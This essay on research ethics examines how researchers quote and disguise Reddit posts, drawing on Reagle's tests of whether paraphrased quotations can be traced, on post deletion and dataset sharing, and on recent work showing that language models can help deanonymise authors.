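
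These counts don't separate sensitive quotations from harmless ones, so a joke from r/funny counts the same as a post from r/SuicideWatch. Some of the 68 papers may also have named only bots or well-known users. Proferes and colleagues don't report how many papers contained both quotations and usernames. Even if all 68 contained both, another 139 quoted people without naming them, and their authors may have thought leaving out the username was enough.

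### From a quotation to a person

Anyone who searches online for a distinctive quote from a paper may find the original post, along with the username and the account's public history. One quoted sentence about a relapse could therefore lead to years of the poster's other comments.

Finding the original post can harm its writer even if nobody learns their legal name. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, points out that people may feel embarrassed, face harassment or have to abandon a pseudonym they have used for years. Someone who already knows the writer, such as an ex-partner, may also recognise them from the posting history alone.

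Researchers can make sources harder to locate by disguising them. Reagle uses three degrees of disguise that Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities, described in 2002:

- **Light:** researchers name the forum and change usernames and some other details, but may quote people word for word. An outsider could probably work out who is who with a little investigation.
- **Moderate:** researchers combine some features of light and heavy disguise to suit the situation.
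- **Heavy:** researchers add some false details and avoid any quotation that a search could link to its writer. Even someone deliberately looking for the person would probably fail.

By this standard, the papers that quoted people and left out their usernames used light disguise at most.

### Reagle's test

Reagle wanted to know whether researchers' attempts at disguise work. He collected 22 reports that used Reddit messages. He found six through Google searches in 2020, three that quoted messages verbatim and three whose authors said they had reworded them. The other 16 came from the 2021 review, after two of its authors gave him their list of papers that paraphrased.

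He took phrases of more than ten words from each report, because shorter ones can't be searched for meaningfully. He looked for them with Google, Reddit's search and RedditSearch, a website that searched Pushshift's archive. He tried whole phrases and unusual fragments, and usually checked no more than the first 20 results. He also interviewed authors from 10 of the reports.

He located sources in all 3 verbatim reports and in 11 of the 19 reworded ones. The second figure includes any report in which he located even one source, so it overstates how often rewording failed. Adding up his results by source shows that he located 38 of 41 sources in the verbatim reports (93%) and roughly 53 of 135 in the reworded ones (39%). Rewording protected most people, but that failure rate is too high for researchers who promise to disguise their sources.

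Some of the failures happened because the researchers in six of the 11 reports had left phrases word for word, contrary to their own policy. One team told Reagle that they had pasted original quotations into their draft, done one round of paraphrasing, and then swapped quotations in and out during peer review. Each of them had probably assumed that someone else was doing the paraphrasing.

The table shows how much the reworded reports differed.

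| What stood out about the report's disguise | Sources located |
|---|---|
| Added one adjective to a 20-word phrase | 3 of 8 |
| Made only slight changes to punctuation | 6 of 13 |
| Changed only names and places | 7 of 11 |
| Reworded messages but printed the exact titles of their threads | 5 of 5 |
| Tested the wording with a broad Google search | 12 of 17 |
| Tested the wording repeatedly with exact and partial searches | 0 of 8 |
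| Drew on at least 12 subreddits and substituted clinical terms | 0 of 11 |

Testing helped if it was thorough. The researcher who tried exact and partial searches kept changing each phrase until nothing came up, and Reagle couldn't locate those sources. Another stopped when a broad Google search for the phrase plus the word "reddit" returned no match, but Reagle found most of those sources by limiting Google to Reddit's pages and using the year given in the report. A third researcher changed details such as gender and location, then checked the result in a Pushshift-based service. Reagle couldn't locate that source either, though the report had only one phrase long enough to try.

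There is little evidence of testing, since only three of the researchers interviewed had clearly tested the disguises in these reports. A phrase is also much easier to find when the collection covers one subreddit in one year than when it covers a dozen subreddits, even with the same amount of rewording.

Reagle calls the work idiosyncratic and relatively small. He found the first six reports by searching for terms such as "privacy" and "fabrication", and the rest came from researchers who said they had paraphrased, so his results can't give a failure rate for Reddit research in general. He searched by hand and used his judgement about when to stop. The search tools have also changed since he collected his data. Reddit extended its search to comments in April 2022, and Pushshift is now only for moderators.

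He did not try to identify anyone, and he knew of no case in which a research report had harmed a Reddit user. That is only mildly reassuring, because a person who gets abuse from a stranger may never learn that the stranger read about them in a paper.

Twitter users seem to be just as easy to trace. Reagle cites a 2018 study by Ayers and colleagues, who identified at least one quoted account holder in 84% of the health papers that quoted tweets.

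### What disguise costs

Rewording a quotation can change its meaning. In *Spinning words as disguise*, Reagle and Gaur put ten quotations from fictional Reddit posts through two commercial rewriting programs. One program turned a woman's "boundaries for a reason" into "borders for a factor". Google still found the original versions of some rewritten sentences. Language models now paraphrase far more fluently, which makes their mistakes harder to notice.

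Even one of the successful disguises in Reagle's test could change a quote's meaning. The researchers who substituted clinical terms gave the example of replacing "shortness of breath" with "edema" or "dyspnea". Dyspnea means shortness of breath, but edema is swelling caused by trapped fluid.

Disguise also makes research harder to check, because readers who can't find a post can't see whether the researcher represented it fairly, or whether it existed. One researcher told Reagle about presenting to sociologists who were upset to learn that the quotes and images were fabricated. Reagle's own study has a similar weakness. He doesn't name the 22 reports, to spare their authors embarrassment, so readers can't repeat his searches.

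In *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources*, Reagle and Gaur (2022) tell researchers to replace unusual words, rearrange sentences, search for the reworded text, and describe their data collection vaguely. This last recommendation conflicts with Proferes and colleagues, who criticised vague descriptions of data in the 727 papers. Reagle and Gaur also recommend a spreadsheet that matches each disguised phrase with its source. They intend it to keep co-authors organised, but a journal editor could also use it to check quotations in confidence.

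Some people would rather be credited than anonymous. One of the reports in Reagle's test named two prominent Reddit users, who welcomed the attention. *Turning to Online Forums for Legal Information* (2025) studied 319 posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Stack Exchange prefers researchers to attribute posts, but the study paraphrased them and left out the links because the posts could have caused legal trouble for employees or their companies.

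Researchers can ask people what they would prefer instead of guessing. The Association of Internet Researchers, whose guidelines Zhang and colleagues describe, recommends that big-data projects wait until publication to seek consent, and then ask only the people they want to quote. A team with a million comments can't ask everyone, but if it quotes only twenty people, it has no excuse for not asking them. If a request might cause distress or never reach the person, researchers can paraphrase the quotation or leave it out.

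### Deleted posts and shared datasets

A shared dataset can expose far more people than a few quotations. In 54 of the 727 papers (7.4%), the authors said they had shared their data with other researchers, often through a link in the paper. Sharing lets others check the analysis and reuse the data, but if someone later deletes a post from Reddit, the shared copies remain.

Reddit users often delete their posts. In *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, Reagle (2023) checked posts from March 2022 about five months later. Users had deleted 48% of those on three popular advice subreddits, about 32% on a group of other sensitive subreddits and about 20% on technology subreddits.

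He interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts. Some had solved their problem, some had received aggressive comments, and some didn't want anyone to see the post on their profile. Most weren't very concerned about copies elsewhere, as long as nobody could easily connect the copies to their identity or other activity. But only about 7% of the people he contacted replied, and those who worry most about privacy may have been the least likely to answer a stranger.

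A researcher who quotes a deleted post may make the connection these users wanted to avoid. In his earlier test, Reagle found phrases from deleted posts in 4 of the 22 reports. In one of these reports, the researchers said they used only posts from people who declared they were on throwaway accounts. But they quoted several people who were explaining why they had not used one, and some of those people had since deleted their posts.

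Researchers can compromise by sharing only post identifiers, the codes that point to each post, along with any labels they added. Another team can then download only the posts that still exist on Reddit. Fiesler has suggested this approach, and Twitter changed its terms to require something similar.

The drawback of sharing identifiers is that the dataset becomes incomplete as users delete posts. Suppose a team collects 1,000 posts from r/relationship_advice as soon as they appear and publishes the identifiers. Reagle found that users had deleted 54% of posts there within about five months, so a second team might be able to download only 460. Those 460 wouldn't be a random sample, because some people delete their posts after aggressive replies. Many of the posts most relevant to a study of hostility would therefore be missing.

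Researchers could avoid much of this by waiting. Reagle followed about 5,400 new posts and found that users made most deletions within the first day or week. By day 40, each subreddit had only a few deletions or removals a day. A team that collected posts after two months would miss posts that had already been deleted or removed, but a second team could later download nearly the same set.

Sharing identifiers also protects deleted posts only if the next team retrieves the posts from Reddit. A team with an old archive could use the same identifiers to recover the deleted text. *Cyber Exodus* and *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* both used Arctic Shift, which offers historical Reddit data in bulk. Both studies excluded posts whose text was already missing, but unless researchers check Reddit itself, this catches only deletions made before the archive last copied a post.

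*Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) studied 4 million posts and shared only their web addresses and labels, partly so that users could still delete what they had written. It also quoted some posts, without usernames or personal details. If a user deletes a quoted post, anyone who later rebuilds the dataset from the addresses won't get that post, but the quotation stays in the paper.

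### Disguise in later studies

Paraphrasing is more common in some fields than in the Reddit corpus. In their 2024 review of 108 qualitative health studies, Zhang and colleagues found 76 that included users' words or paraphrases of them. Of these, 52 quoted verbatim and 24 (32%) paraphrased, compared with 8% in the Reddit corpus. Only 9 of the 108 studies used Reddit, so the difference doesn't show that Reddit research has improved.

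Researchers in only 2 of the 76 studies said they had put each quotation into a search engine to make sure it didn't lead to the original post. Zhang and colleagues give inconsistent counts of the studies that didn't explain their paraphrasing, with 4 of 24 in their results and 13 of 25 in their discussion. Either way, readers of most of the paraphrased studies can't tell whether the paraphrasing hides the original posts. Only 8 of the 52 studies with verbatim quotations had explicit informed consent.

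Some recent Reddit researchers have been more careful. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* paraphrases the posts it quotes. The team searched for the paraphrases on Google and Reddit and revised them until they could no longer be traced to the original posts. They also blurred or removed personal details, and they acknowledge that these changes made the quotes somewhat less faithful. Before the analysis, they excluded every deleted or removed post, which cut their collection from 388,108 posts to 216,441.

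*Cyber Exodus* used composites, which are paraphrased examples that combine material from the posts it studied. Because a composite has no single source, it is hard to trace, but readers also have to trust that it represents what people wrote.

Other teams withheld details about where a quotation came from. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* paraphrases teenagers' posts and leaves subreddit names out of its results. But it labels each quotation with the AI product it was about, so a reader who sees "Character.AI" can guess where to look first. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) omits usernames, links, timestamps and community names, and quotes only short excerpts. Short excerpts may help, since Reagle didn't try to search for phrases of ten words or fewer.

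Sometimes the research question limits how much researchers can disguise their sources. *Can't believe I'm crying over an anime girl* (2025) is about fans who grieve when VTubers, entertainers who perform as animated characters, retire or lose their contracts. The researchers reworded quotations to keep people from finding the originals through online searches, but they named the subreddits because they wanted to compare those communities. They call this moderate disguise, following Bruckman.

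All these researchers wrote about how they protected users, so their papers can't show what is typical.

### Language models and traceability

A language model may be able to identify who wrote a paraphrased quote even when a search engine can't find the original, because it can also recognise a person's style or match facts about them. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the latest models can sometimes name an author, including the account behind a Reddit post, from a single text. When the researchers had a model rewrite texts to hide their authors' style, accuracy fell for nearly every kind of writing, but authors already familiar to the models remained easier to identify. Of 34 stories by very familiar authors, one model correctly attributed 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The risk is therefore greatest for people who have written a lot in public,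 and probably much lower for someone who posted once from a throwaway account.

Ordinary paraphrasing may leave much of a person's style intact. *I Am No One* (2026) tested software that profiles a writer's style and rewrites the text to conceal it. On one set of texts, the software reduced the score for identifying authors from 66 to 26 out of 100, while ordinary paraphrasing reduced it only to 53.

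Models can also connect whole accounts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, split each Reddit user's history into two periods with a year between them, and tested whether models could match the two. The models matched about a third of users when set so that 99% of their matches were correct. An older method matched almost nobody, even when the researchers allowed it more mistakes. In a separate test on film subreddits, people who had discussed more of the same films in both sets of posts were much easier to match.

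Lermen and colleagues warn that these tests may overstate the success rate, because two halves of one account are more alike than two separate accounts belonging to the same person would be. For ethical reasons, they didn't try to unmask Reddit users who were actually pseudonymous. Even so, they conclude that identifying people no longer takes enough time and effort to protect them.

This makes locating a source more serious than it was when Reagle ran his test. In 2021, a reader who found a post would have had to go through the user's long history by hand, and most would not have done it. Now a model can do much of that work, so leaving the username off a verbatim quotation protects people less than it used to.

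The added risk for a paraphrased quotation is less clear, because none of these three studies tested the short, reworded excerpts that researchers publish. But researchers can't easily withdraw an excerpt after publication, so the rewording has to conceal the source from later tools as well as the ones they used to test it.
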